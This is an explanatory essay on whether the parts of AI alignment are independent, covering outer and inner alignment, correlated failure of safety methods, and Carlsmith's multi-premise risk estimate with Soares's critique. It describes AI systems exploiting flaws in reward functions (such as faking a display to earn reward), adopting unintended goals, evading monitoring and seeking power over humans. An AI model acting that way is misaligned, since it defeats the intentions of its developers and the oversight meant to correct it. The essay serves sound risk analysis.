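# Are the parts of the AI alignment problem independently hard, and must every part be solved?

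## What are the parts of alignment, and what would it mean for them to be independent?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is highly capable. The task is hard partly because developers train modern systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They run a neural network on many examples, score its outputs with a formula (a loss function, where lower is better, or a reward function, where higher is better), and adjust the network's internal numbers based on the score. They can't be sure how the network will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

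Researchers usually divide alignment into parts, and some estimate the danger of advanced AI by giving each part a probability and combining the figures. These estimates make assumptions about whether the parts are independent and whether a good outcome requires solving all of them. The parts are independent if learning that researchers have solved one should not change anyone's confidence that they will solve the rest. Both assumptions are unclear until "part" is defined, and writers on alignment use the word for three kinds of thing.

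### Component problems, safety methods and premises

A part of alignment is most often a component problem that researchers can solve or leave unsolved. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) imagines a robot being trained to find a gold coin in mazes. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the robot seems to have reached the coin. The developer has to specify the right goal, get the robot to adopt it, and make sure it keeps that goal in new situations. The button specifies the goal imperfectly, since a robot could earn the reward without touching gold by putting a convincing video display in front of the glass. The robot might also adopt a different aim that earns the same reward, such as touching metal disks. And a robot that went for gold in every training maze might go for silver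 in the next building. These last two failures are hard to tell apart, because a robot that seeks gold coins and one that seeks metal disks behave the same way until a silver coin turns up.

A part can also be a method for making a system safe. Developers might train a chatbot on human ratings of its answers and also adjust the network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, hoping that one method works where the other fails. This approach is called defence in depth, which means using several methods so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) study redundant methods of this kind, each of which is meant to be enough on its own.

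Finally, a part can be a premise in an argument about risk. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report treats catastrophe as depending on six conditions all being true. One is that developers will have strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of system.

Mixing these up leads to mistakes about whether risk goes up or down, as well as by how much. A low probability that researchers solve a component problem is bad news, while a low probability for one of Carlsmith's premises is good news. A failed method may do no harm if another method works in its place, but there may be no substitute for solving a component problem.

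### A division need not follow natural joints

The best-known list of alignment's parts has two entries, outer alignment and inner alignment. In the original definitions, which Turner quotes, outer alignment means matching the loss function to the programmer's intentions, and inner alignment means matching the trained network's objective to that loss function. In the maze, the outer problem concerns the button and the inner problem concerns what the robot ends up going after.

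Different authors draw the line between outer and inner misalignment in different places. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts with cases where a trained system acts competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give a low one. Ngo then points out that when the new environment differs greatly from the old one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it, so the same behaviour can count as outer or inner depending on which extension is used. Besides, the rewards and the way the network tends to generalise both contribute to every action. He adds that the line may move over time. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activity as well as its outward behaviour, some failures that used to count as inner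 will count as outer, because they will be failures to reward the right thing.

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes the outer problem as overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, and the inner problem as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that the good behaviour carries over to cases nobody can check. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, prefers instead to separate how to aim a highly general AI at anything from where to aim it, and considers the "how" harder. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* treats the distinction between outer and inner as a choice about how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process.

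Independence is therefore a property of a particular list of parts, not of alignment itself. For example, better methods for reading the internals of networks would help mainly with the inner problem if rewards may depend only on outward behaviour. If rewards may also depend on internal activity, the same methods would help with the outer problem too, and progress on the two problems would be correlated. Two forecasters who divide the problem differently could therefore report different correlations between "outer" and "inner" while agreeing on all the facts.

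### Whether the halves are harder than the whole

Turner argues that dividing alignment into outer and inner alignment turns one hard problem into two, each of which may be harder than the original.

Turner criticizes a three-step plan: capture what people want in a scoring procedure, train the AI with that procedure, and get the AI to care only about scoring well. If the last step works for an AI that is supposed to make diamonds, the AI will choose a plan that exploits a flaw in the procedure over an honest plan that scores lower, even if the honest plan would make more diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that such exploits exist, because the space of possible plans is exponentially large, the AI searching it may be superintelligent, and judgements about the real world follow no crisp rule. The outer half of the problem therefore requires a procedure that holds up even when a superintelligence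 tries to exploit it. He notes that nobody has found one, even for making diamonds or for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else.

Turner thinks that developers don't need a perfect reward function. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. Similarly, an imperfect reward may still produce a network that seeks diamonds. As evidence, he points out that human brains contain reward circuitry, yet most people don't live to maximise its output. He regards human values as inner alignment failures that turned out well. He counts this as roughly one bit of evidence against the outer/inner approach, which doubles the odds against it but doesn't rule it out.

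A defence of dividing the problem came the same year from davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, written by a researcher who publishes under that name. It concedes that inner alignment as usually stated is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system, and puts a revised pair in its place:

- Reward specification means finding a function J that scores policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how the system acts, such that any policy scoring within a small margin of the maximum is safe.
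- Adequate policy learning means having a training process that produces, with probability greater than some value p, a policy within that margin.

If both hold, training produces a safe policy with probability greater than p, whatever the network looks like inside. But J has to evaluate what a policy does in every situation, including rare ones that training may never sample. In the discussion below the essay, Turner replied that some policies would almost certainly exploit flaws in J. davidad agreed that this was true of most candidates for J and counted it as part of the outer problem. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, objected that J would need a very accurate model of the world, and thought it was hopeless to define one so robustly.

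The revised pair survives as a matter of logic, whatever its prospects in practice, but davidad claims only that it is sufficient and helpful, and calls it unnecessary. That has a direct consequence for anyone putting numbers on the parts. If solving A and solving B would together be enough, and other routes to alignment exist, then

P(alignment) ≥ P(A and B),

and the probability of solving both is a floor under the chance of success. Reading it as the chance of success itself requires the further assumption that A and B are both necessary, which is what Turner disputes. His positive case is thinner than his criticism, since it leans on a single species and he declines in the essay to propose a training method of his own. Still, the criticism alone is enough to make the assumption of necessity something that needs an argument.

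The outer and inner problems are linked, because how good a solution to the outer problem must be depends on how developers approach the inner one. An AI that only loosely adopts the score as its aim may work despite flaws in the scoring procedure, while an AI that adopts the score completely will look for those flaws.

### Independence and its opposites

A probability, in this field, is mostly a degree of belief: a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is in a claim, given what they know. Nobody can run the development of advanced AI a thousand times and count the disasters. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. A and B are independent if P(B | A) = P(B), or equivalently if

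P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

For more than two claims to be independent, the product rule must hold for every subset of them, not just each pair. Two claims A and B are positively correlated if the truth of one makes the other more probable, so that P(B | A) is greater than P(B). Correlations often result from a common cause, which is a single fact that affects several outcomes.

Suppose two guests are coming to dinner on the same railway line, which breaks down on 20% of evenings. Each guest has a 90% chance of being late if it breaks down and a 10% chance otherwise. Once the host knows whether the line has broken down, learning that one guest is late doesn't change the probability that the other is. Each guest is late with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Both are late with probability 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17, compared with about 0.07 if their lateness were independent. A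 host who knows only that the first guest is late should therefore raise the probability for the second from 26% to about 65%, even though neither guest affects the other.

That is dependence in the world, because one fact, the broken line, makes both guests late. Dependence in belief can arise without any such fact. Suppose the guests drive in from opposite directions, on roads with nothing in common, and the host used the same old map to predict both arrival times. If the first guest arrives half an hour later than predicted, the host has reason to distrust the map and so to expect the second guest to be late too, even though nothing on the first road has slowed the second car. Both kinds of dependence make P(B | A) differ from P(B), but they differ in what an intervention would achieve. Repairing the railway would get both guests to dinner on time, whereas a new map would only improve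 the host's forecast.

Alignment has both kinds. How networks generalise from their training is a fact about the world. If they readily learn features that nobody intended, a network trained to imitate human judgements of good behaviour may learn the wrong standard, and a system trained against that standard may learn the wrong aim. The same fact makes both component problems hard, and a better training method could ease both.

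When one forecaster supplies all the estimates, they can be dependent in belief. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment as models grew. He gave 20–25% for training systems by trial and error on long tasks that involve influencing the world. By 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5% because larger models had mostly stayed free of the problem, but he still considered long-task training the greatest concern, since developers had done little of it. Whether the good news about pre-training should have lowered the second figure too depends on how he reached the two estimates. If he based both on one general picture of how networks acquire goals, an error in that picture would affect both, but if he used separate arguments about separate mechanisms, he had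 much less reason to change them together.

### Needing every part, or only one

A conjunction joins claims with "and" and is true only if all of them are true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable claim in it. A disjunction joins claims with "or" and is true if at least one of them is true, so it is at least as probable as the most probable claim in it.

Discussions of AI risk often describe the same situation as both a conjunction and a disjunction. If survival requires solutions to A, B and C, then survival is a conjunction, because all three must be solved, and catastrophe is a disjunction, because failure on any one is enough. If each solution has a probability of 0.8 and the three are independent, survival has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 and catastrophe 0.488. "Alignment risk is disjunctive" and "survival is conjunctive" are therefore the same claim, and offering them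 as separate reasons for pessimism counts one reason twice. The disagreement is between this view and the view that catastrophe is the conjunction, which would require several conditions to hold together. The EA Forum entry lists Carlsmith's six conditions as an example of the conjunctive view of catastrophe, and Soares's essay on ways things could go wrong as an example of the disjunctive view.

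The parts of alignment have an all-needed structure if the outcome is good only when every part is solved. They have a one-suffices structure if one working protection is enough to prevent catastrophe. Dung and Mai illustrate the second case with ten safety methods, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten methods fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the methods all fail in the same cases, nine of the ten add no protection and the probability of catastrophe stays at 10%.

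Most realistic cases are mixtures. In the EA Forum entry's example, catastrophe happens if (A and B) or C. A could be training that leaves a system with a harmful goal, B monitoring that misses it, and C thieves copying the system and stripping out its safeguards. If these have independent probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 0.06 + 0.1 − 0.006 = 0.154, where the subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which all three happen. To avoid catastrophe, people must prevent the theft, but they need only one of the other two parts, a good goal or good monitoring. Drawing on work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Ngo similarly suggests that how well developers have to solve alignment may depend on how many other defences against misbehaviour they have.

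## How does correlation change the overall probability of failure?

Suppose that alignment has five parts and that researchers have a 0.6 chance of solving each one. (The figure is made up to keep the arithmetic simple.) This doesn't yet fix the chance of a good outcome, which also depends on how many of the parts are needed and on whether successes tend to come together. If the parts are independent, the product rule gives

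P(all five solved) = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

P(all five unsolved) = 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 92% in the all-needed structure and about 1% in the one-suffices structure. Dropping the independence assumption changes both figures a great deal, in opposite directions.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Some limits apply however the parts are related. Solving all five is a conjunction, so its probability is at most 0.6. For the lower limit, consider the chance that at least one part stays unsolved. This is at most the sum of the five separate chances of failure, because adding them counts any case with two or more failures more than once. Therefore

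P(all solved) ≥ 1 − (sum of the failure probabilities),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Here the failure probabilities add up to 2, so the lower limit is zero. The same reasoning puts the probability that all five fail between 0 and 0.4. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

Each limit can be reached. If the parts are always either all solved or all unsolved, researchers solve all five with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. If a fixed budget instead always pays for exactly three solutions, chosen at random, each part still has a 0.6 chance of being solved, but the probability of solving all five is zero, and so is the probability of solving none.

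When each part is likely to be solved, the probability of solving all of them has tighter bounds, but the probability that all fail can still be far from the estimate that assumes independence. If each of five parts has a 0.95 chance of being solved, the probability of solving all five must lie between 0.75 and 0.95, and independence gives 0.774. The probability that all five fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, while independence gives about 0.0000003. Someone who is confident about every part can therefore be badly wrong about dependence and still get a usable estimate of success if all five parts must be solved. If solving any one part is enough, the same mistake could understate the risk of failure by a factor of up to 160,000.

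In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a risk analysis report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) recommend using bounds like these when analysts don't know how events are related. They warn against assuming independence by default, and note that in engineering practice common causes often account for more failures than separate random faults do. But analysts can learn very little from a range of 0 to 0.6. To narrow it, they need some account of why the parts would succeed or fail together.

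### An easy world and a hard world

One simple account is a common cause with two possible values. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the world is "easy", perhaps because networks generalise from their training in the way developers hope, and that researchers then solve each part with probability 0.95. Otherwise the world is "hard" and the probability is 0.25 for each part. Within either world the parts are independent. Each part still has an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.6, exactly as before, but now

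P(all five solved) = 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.387

P(all five unsolved) = 0.5 × 0.05⁵ + 0.5 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.119.

Compared with independence, solving everything is about five times as likely, and failing at everything is more than eleven times as likely.

These figures rise because each result is evidence about which world we are in. Before any results, the probability of the easy world is 0.5. Solving one part raises it to 0.79, and raises the chance of solving a second part from 0.6 to 0.80. If researchers keep succeeding, the chances for the third, fourth and fifth parts are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95. Multiplying the chances for all five parts gives a 0.387 probability of solving them all. Similarly, one failure raises the chance of failing on the next part from 0.4 to 0.71, and with more failures that chance approaches 0.75.

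The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for equally probable events that always occur together. For two parts with the same chance p of being solved, it equals

(P(both solved) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The chance of solving both of two given parts is 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.4825, so their correlation coefficient is (0.4825 − 0.36) / 0.24, or about 0.51.

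### Why the same correlation helps in one structure and hurts in the other

A good outcome might require solving two, three or four of the parts, rather than all five or only one. The table gives the probability of a good outcome for each requirement. Its last two columns show the extreme arrangements from the discussion of the Fréchet bounds.

| Parts needed | Independent | Easy and hard worlds | All solved or none | Always exactly three |
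|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.078 | 0.387 | 0.6 | 0 |
| At least four | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.6 | 0 |
| At least three | 0.683 | 0.551 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least two | 0.913 | 0.684 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least one | 0.990 | 0.881 | 0.6 | 1 |

Apart from rounding, every column adds up to 3. A case in which researchers solve exactly four parts counts towards four of the rows, so the column's total is the average number of parts solved. That average is 5 × 0.6 = 3, however the parts are correlated. If a common cause raises the probabilities near the top of the table, it must therefore lower others further down.

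With a common cause, middling results become rarer and extreme results more common. This helps if all five parts must be solved, because the most likely result under independence is three solved parts, which is no better than none. But it hurts if one solved part is enough, since nearly all the middling results already met that requirement. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) documents this pattern in real systems. When three models processed the same item, they all succeeded or all failed more often than in the baseline used for comparison, and mixed results were rarer.

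If solving three of the five parts is enough, the common cause lowers the chance of success from 0.683 to 0.551. Researchers almost always solve at least three in the easy world, but only about one time in ten in the hard world. Success therefore depends mostly on which world it is, and the two are equally likely. More correlation doesn't always lower the chance further, since it would rise back to 0.6 if researchers always solved either all the parts or none.

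Correlation can also make it easier to meet a requirement of three parts out of five. Suppose each part had only a 0.4 chance of being solved, the average of 0.75 in the easy world and 0.05 in the hard one. The probability of solving at least three would then be 0.317 under independence and 0.449 with the two worlds. Researchers would solve two parts on average, so they would need an unusually good result, and correlation makes such results more common. As a rough guide, a common cause helps when the number of parts needed is well above the average number solved, and hurts when it is well below. Correlation also changes how often a single part decides the outcome, given how the others turned out.

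### Longer lists

The assumption of independence matters more as the list gets longer. With twenty parts, each with a 0.6 chance of being solved, the probability of solving all of them is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, if they are independent. If the chances instead depend on whether the world is easy or hard, as in the example above, it is about 0.18. Expanding the list from five parts to twenty therefore cuts the probability of solving them all by a factor of about 2,000 under independence, but only roughly halves it when the parts share this common cause.

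When one working protection is enough, correlation instead raises the probability of overall failure. Twenty independent protections, each with a 0.4 chance of failing, would all fail about once in 90 million cases. With the two worlds, they would all fail about once in 630 cases, because each one fails three times out of four in the hard world. Extra protections still help, but far less than they would if they failed independently.

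A list can also get longer because someone divides the same parts more finely, for example by splitting each of the five parts into four steps without adding any new requirement. The chance of completing all four steps of a part must still be 0.6, so the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, must average about 0.88. Giving all twenty steps 0.6 would make survival look far less likely only because the list was longer.

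If the additional parts are separate requirements, the common cause slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Even in the easy world, each part has a 5% chance of failing, so every added part lowers the probability of solving them all. With a hundred parts, that probability is about 0.003, and it approaches zero as the list grows.

A common cause can keep the probability of solving every part above a fixed floor, however long the list grows, if it guarantees success on any part that might be added. Suppose the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, and researchers are certain to solve every part in the easy world but solve each with probability 0.2 in the hard one. Each part still has a 0.6 chance overall, but the probability of solving all of them can never fall below 0.5. There can also be a floor without certainty, if the risk from each added part shrinks fast enough. If the parts' chances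 of failure in the easy world were 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, halving each time, their sum would never exceed 0.1. By the lower Fréchet bound, researchers would then solve everything in that world with a probability of at least 0.9, and overall with a probability of at least 0.45. The effect of adding parts to a long list therefore depends on how much risk of their own the later parts still carry once the earlier ones have gone well.

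Correlation can also put a floor under the risk when protections are redundant. If there is a 0.25 chance of a world in which no protection works, the probability of catastrophe can't fall below 0.25, even with a thousand protections. Lowering that floor would require adding a protection that works in that world or making that world less likely.

### Varying difficulty is enough to create dependence

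The common cause in the example acts only by making every part easier or harder at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences of this kind of variation for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make flight-control programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the computer take a majority vote on the output. They hoped that separately written versions would fail independently, but the paper showed that writing them separately does not guarantee this.

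Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. If two teams work separately, then for any given input the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and rearranging that gives

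P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of the inputs' average difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs that come up are equally difficult. When it is positive, even programs by teams that have never communicated will fail together more often than independence predicts.

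The same formula applies to the dinner guests on the unreliable railway line. Their average chance of being late was 0.26 and the variance between evenings was about 0.102, so the chance that both were late was 0.26² + 0.102, or about 0.17. In the five-part example, the chance of failing on a part is 0.05 in the easy world and 0.75 in the hard one. The average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.1225, so two given parts both fail with probability 0.16 + 0.1225 = 0.2825. The chance of solving both also rises by 0.1225, from 0.36 to 0.4825. A common cause of this kind therefore makes joint success more likely whenever it makes joint failure more likely.

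Eckhardt and Lee point out that even highly reliable programs can be far from failing independently, because the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, however low it is on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with a program that faces only five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it correctly. A randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of occasions. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 0.003% of occasions, but they both fail on 0.37%. Adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of them happen on two difficult inputs that defeat most versions.

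With majority voting, the effect can be large even when difficult inputs are rare. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions of a program, each failing on average once in 5,000 inputs, would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but it would take seventeen with the spread of difficulty they assumed. They chose that spread for illustration because they had little data on how difficulty varies in practice. Experiments with separately written programs have since found more joint failures than independence predicts. When language models write the programs, majority voting brings less than half the gain expected under independence, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

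Majority voting also has a minimum failure rate that adding versions can't remove. If more than half of all possible versions fail on some input, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Similarly, suppose that alignment required solving only a majority of the parts. As the number of parts grew, the chance of success would approach 1 if the parts were independent, since each has a better than even chance of being solved. With the easy and hard worlds, it would approach 0.5, the probability of the easy world.

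Variation in difficulty is enough to make failures dependent, but other factors can too. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that operate computers, found that a model's failures on the separate checks within a task tend to occur together rather than independently. For several leading models, this clustering remained on easy and intermediate tasks after the analysis controlled for how difficult other models found those tasks.

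### When different methods find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee treated all the teams as drawing from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and

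P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance between the two methods' difficulties is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, both methods fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, safety method A fails with probability 0.05 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, while method B fails with probability 0.75 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Each method fails with probability 0.4 overall, but both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, compared with 0.16 if the failures were independent. A developer who needs only one method to work is therefore much safer with this pair than with an independent one. If both methods had to work, the pair would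 be worse than an independent one, because both succeed with probability 0.2375 instead of 0.36.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance, meaning that the methods have opposite weaknesses, in a real project. They knew of one experiment with a negative value, which they called contrived, and showing it had required dozens of programs. They still recommended using different methods, because two equally reliable methods should fail together less often than one method used twice, even if their weaknesses partly overlap. A second method that is very different but much worse may not be worth having. The advice also applies most clearly when one working version is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two working versions out of three, and Littlewood and colleagues note that using different methods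 can make such systems less reliable.

### Averages over inputs and averages over worlds

These formulas apply to alignment, but there they average over something different. The software models average over program inputs. A flight computer receives easy and difficult inputs on the same day, so engineers can run two programs a million times and count how often both fail. The five-part example averages over possible worlds, only one of which is real, and the 0.5 for each expresses someone's uncertainty about which one it is.

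The 0.387 probability of solving all five parts is therefore an average of 0.774 in the easy world and 0.001 in the hard one. A forecaster who learned which world it was would use that world's figure instead, and would no longer see a correlation between the parts. So two forecasters can disagree about the correlation simply because one of them already feels sure which world it is.

Nobody can therefore measure the variance by repeated trials either, as a software engineer could in principle. Estimates have to come from reasoning about the common causes and how strongly each affects the parts. A safety method may be subject to variation between inputs as well as uncertainty about the world, since some inputs can be harder than others for every method even once the world is known. Experiments on existing systems can measure the variation between inputs, but it may not match the uncertainty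 about how future systems will turn out.

### Correlations between pairs are not enough

Knowing the correlation between every pair of parts is not enough to determine the chance of solving them all. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, each of these claims has probability 1/2: the first coin lands heads, the second coin lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of the claims are both true with probability 1/4, so every pair is independent. But if two of them are true, the third must be true as well, so all three are true with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that full independence would give. If the third claim is instead that the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three claims cannot all be true.

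The coin example also shows that when every part is needed, whether positive correlation helps depends on its source. Suppose the three claims follow the "the coins differ" version nine times out of ten, and the tenth time are all true or all false with equal probability. Every pair then has a positive correlation of 0.1, but the probability that all three are true is 0.05, compared with 0.125 under independence. A common cause that makes every part easier or harder together, and leaves them otherwise independent, can't lower the probability of solving them all in this way. For example, 0.6 is the average of 0.95 and 0.25, but the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.25⁵ is greater than 0.6⁵ because the fifth power rises more and more steeply.

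Two common causes that each affect every part alike can produce the same correlation between pairs but very different probabilities of solving every part or failing on every part. For example, there might be a 0.254 chance that researchers can't solve any part, and otherwise a 0.804 chance of solving each one. Every part again has a 0.6 chance overall, and the correlation between any two is again about 0.51. But the probability of solving all five is now 0.25, compared with 0.39 in the easy and hard worlds, and the probability of failing on all five is 0.25 instead of 0.12. With twenty parts, the probability of failing on all of them is still 0.25 in this example, but only 0.0016 in the easy and hard worlds.

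Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. He gave 67 language models from 21 providers the same competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the 330 problems that every model had attempted. A system that picks one of the models' answers would also fail on those problems, which limits the gain from combining them. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of language models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Chen attributes the difference to a shared kind of failure that affects the whole group at once and that pairwise statistics can't represent, much like the world in which no part is solvable.

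The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. The gap also depends on how one measures correlation. A simpler version of the model used the plain correlation coefficient between right and wrong answers and predicted a rate of 0.16%, so the observed rate would have looked more than thirty times too high. Chen reports that an earlier version of his own analysis made this mistake.

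The average correlation between several protections can therefore be a poor guide to the risk that they all fail. It is more useful to estimate directly how likely a single cause is to defeat them all.

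## Does multiplying the steps to catastrophe understate the risk?

Forecasters sometimes estimate the risk from AI by listing the steps that would lead to catastrophe, assigning each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used this method and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070. Some researchers thought this was far too low and blamed the method, saying that a long enough list of steps can make almost any event look improbable.

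### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He gave each of his six premises a probability conditional on the ones before it:

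1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
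6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.051.

The two 40% figures lower the product most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves acceptably in the conditions it actually encounters, since developers can test it, monitor it and limit what it can do. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human control. But he thought that a world with that much damage from AI would already be in a dire position.

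These figures were one person's tentative opinions in 2021. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. A reader who regards the first two premises as settled and keeps the other four figures gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

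Carlsmith described three ways an estimate like his could go wrong. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. He accepted that this last point applied to his own argument, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added only a percentage point or two for such cases.

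To check for the other two biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that the check was worth much, because he was used to thinking about the six premises. He also disagreed that a shorter list is always safer. A short list, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to be true. And biases in one method don't show that another is better.

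### Soares's objection

Soares (2021) gave the fullest criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was much higher. He suspected Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps and gives each a moderate probability without conditioning enough on the earlier ones, so the overall probability comes out too low.

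Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain about a step will say something near 50%. With n steps, the product is then about

1 / 2ⁿ,

which is 1/64 (about 1.6%) for six steps and 1/8 (12.5%) for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format of the argument.

Carlsmith's figures fit this description only roughly. His six probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.61, and the three in his shorter version have a geometric mean of 0.36. If he had just written down middling numbers, shortening the list should have made his answer several times higher, but it stayed at 5%. This doesn't show that he was unbiased, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

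Soares also argued that the later steps should look much more likely once the early ones have happened. If someone lists a series of surprising steps in advance and the first one or two then happen, that person was probably right about something, and some underlying force is probably driving all the steps. Soares thinks the probabilities of the remaining steps should then be so high that splitting the claim further could not lower the total much.

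The easy and hard worlds worked in the same way, since each success made the next one more likely. Suppose each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening in one world and a 10% chance in the other, and the two worlds are equally likely. All six steps then happen with probability 27%, about 17 times the result of giving each step a 50% chance and multiplying. Each further step would still reduce the total by about a tenth. Soares's stronger claim, that splitting the path into more steps should hardly matter, is true only if the underlying force makes the later steps nearly certain.

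Soares gave his own quick estimates for the same six premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes great damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
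| Product | 5% | 69% |

For the version with three premises, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought both of his totals were too low, and he took the difference between them as a sign that he had failed to condition fully himself.

The 8-point difference between Soares's two answers is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, and better conditioning on the later steps could close only part of that gap. If Carlsmith's first three figures are right and the last three premises are certain given the earlier ones, the total is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 21%. Even if everything after the first premise were certain, the total would be 65%, still below both of Soares's answers. The two men mostly disagreed about AI itself, particularly about premises 3 and 5. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 40% for those two premises and kept his other figures, he would have reached 13%.

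On premise 5, Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also didn't expect people to learn much from a smaller disaster. He argued that the coronavirus pandemic had been a $10 trillion warning, and he expected governments to do little about the next one. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that the public had reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and intense international coordination.

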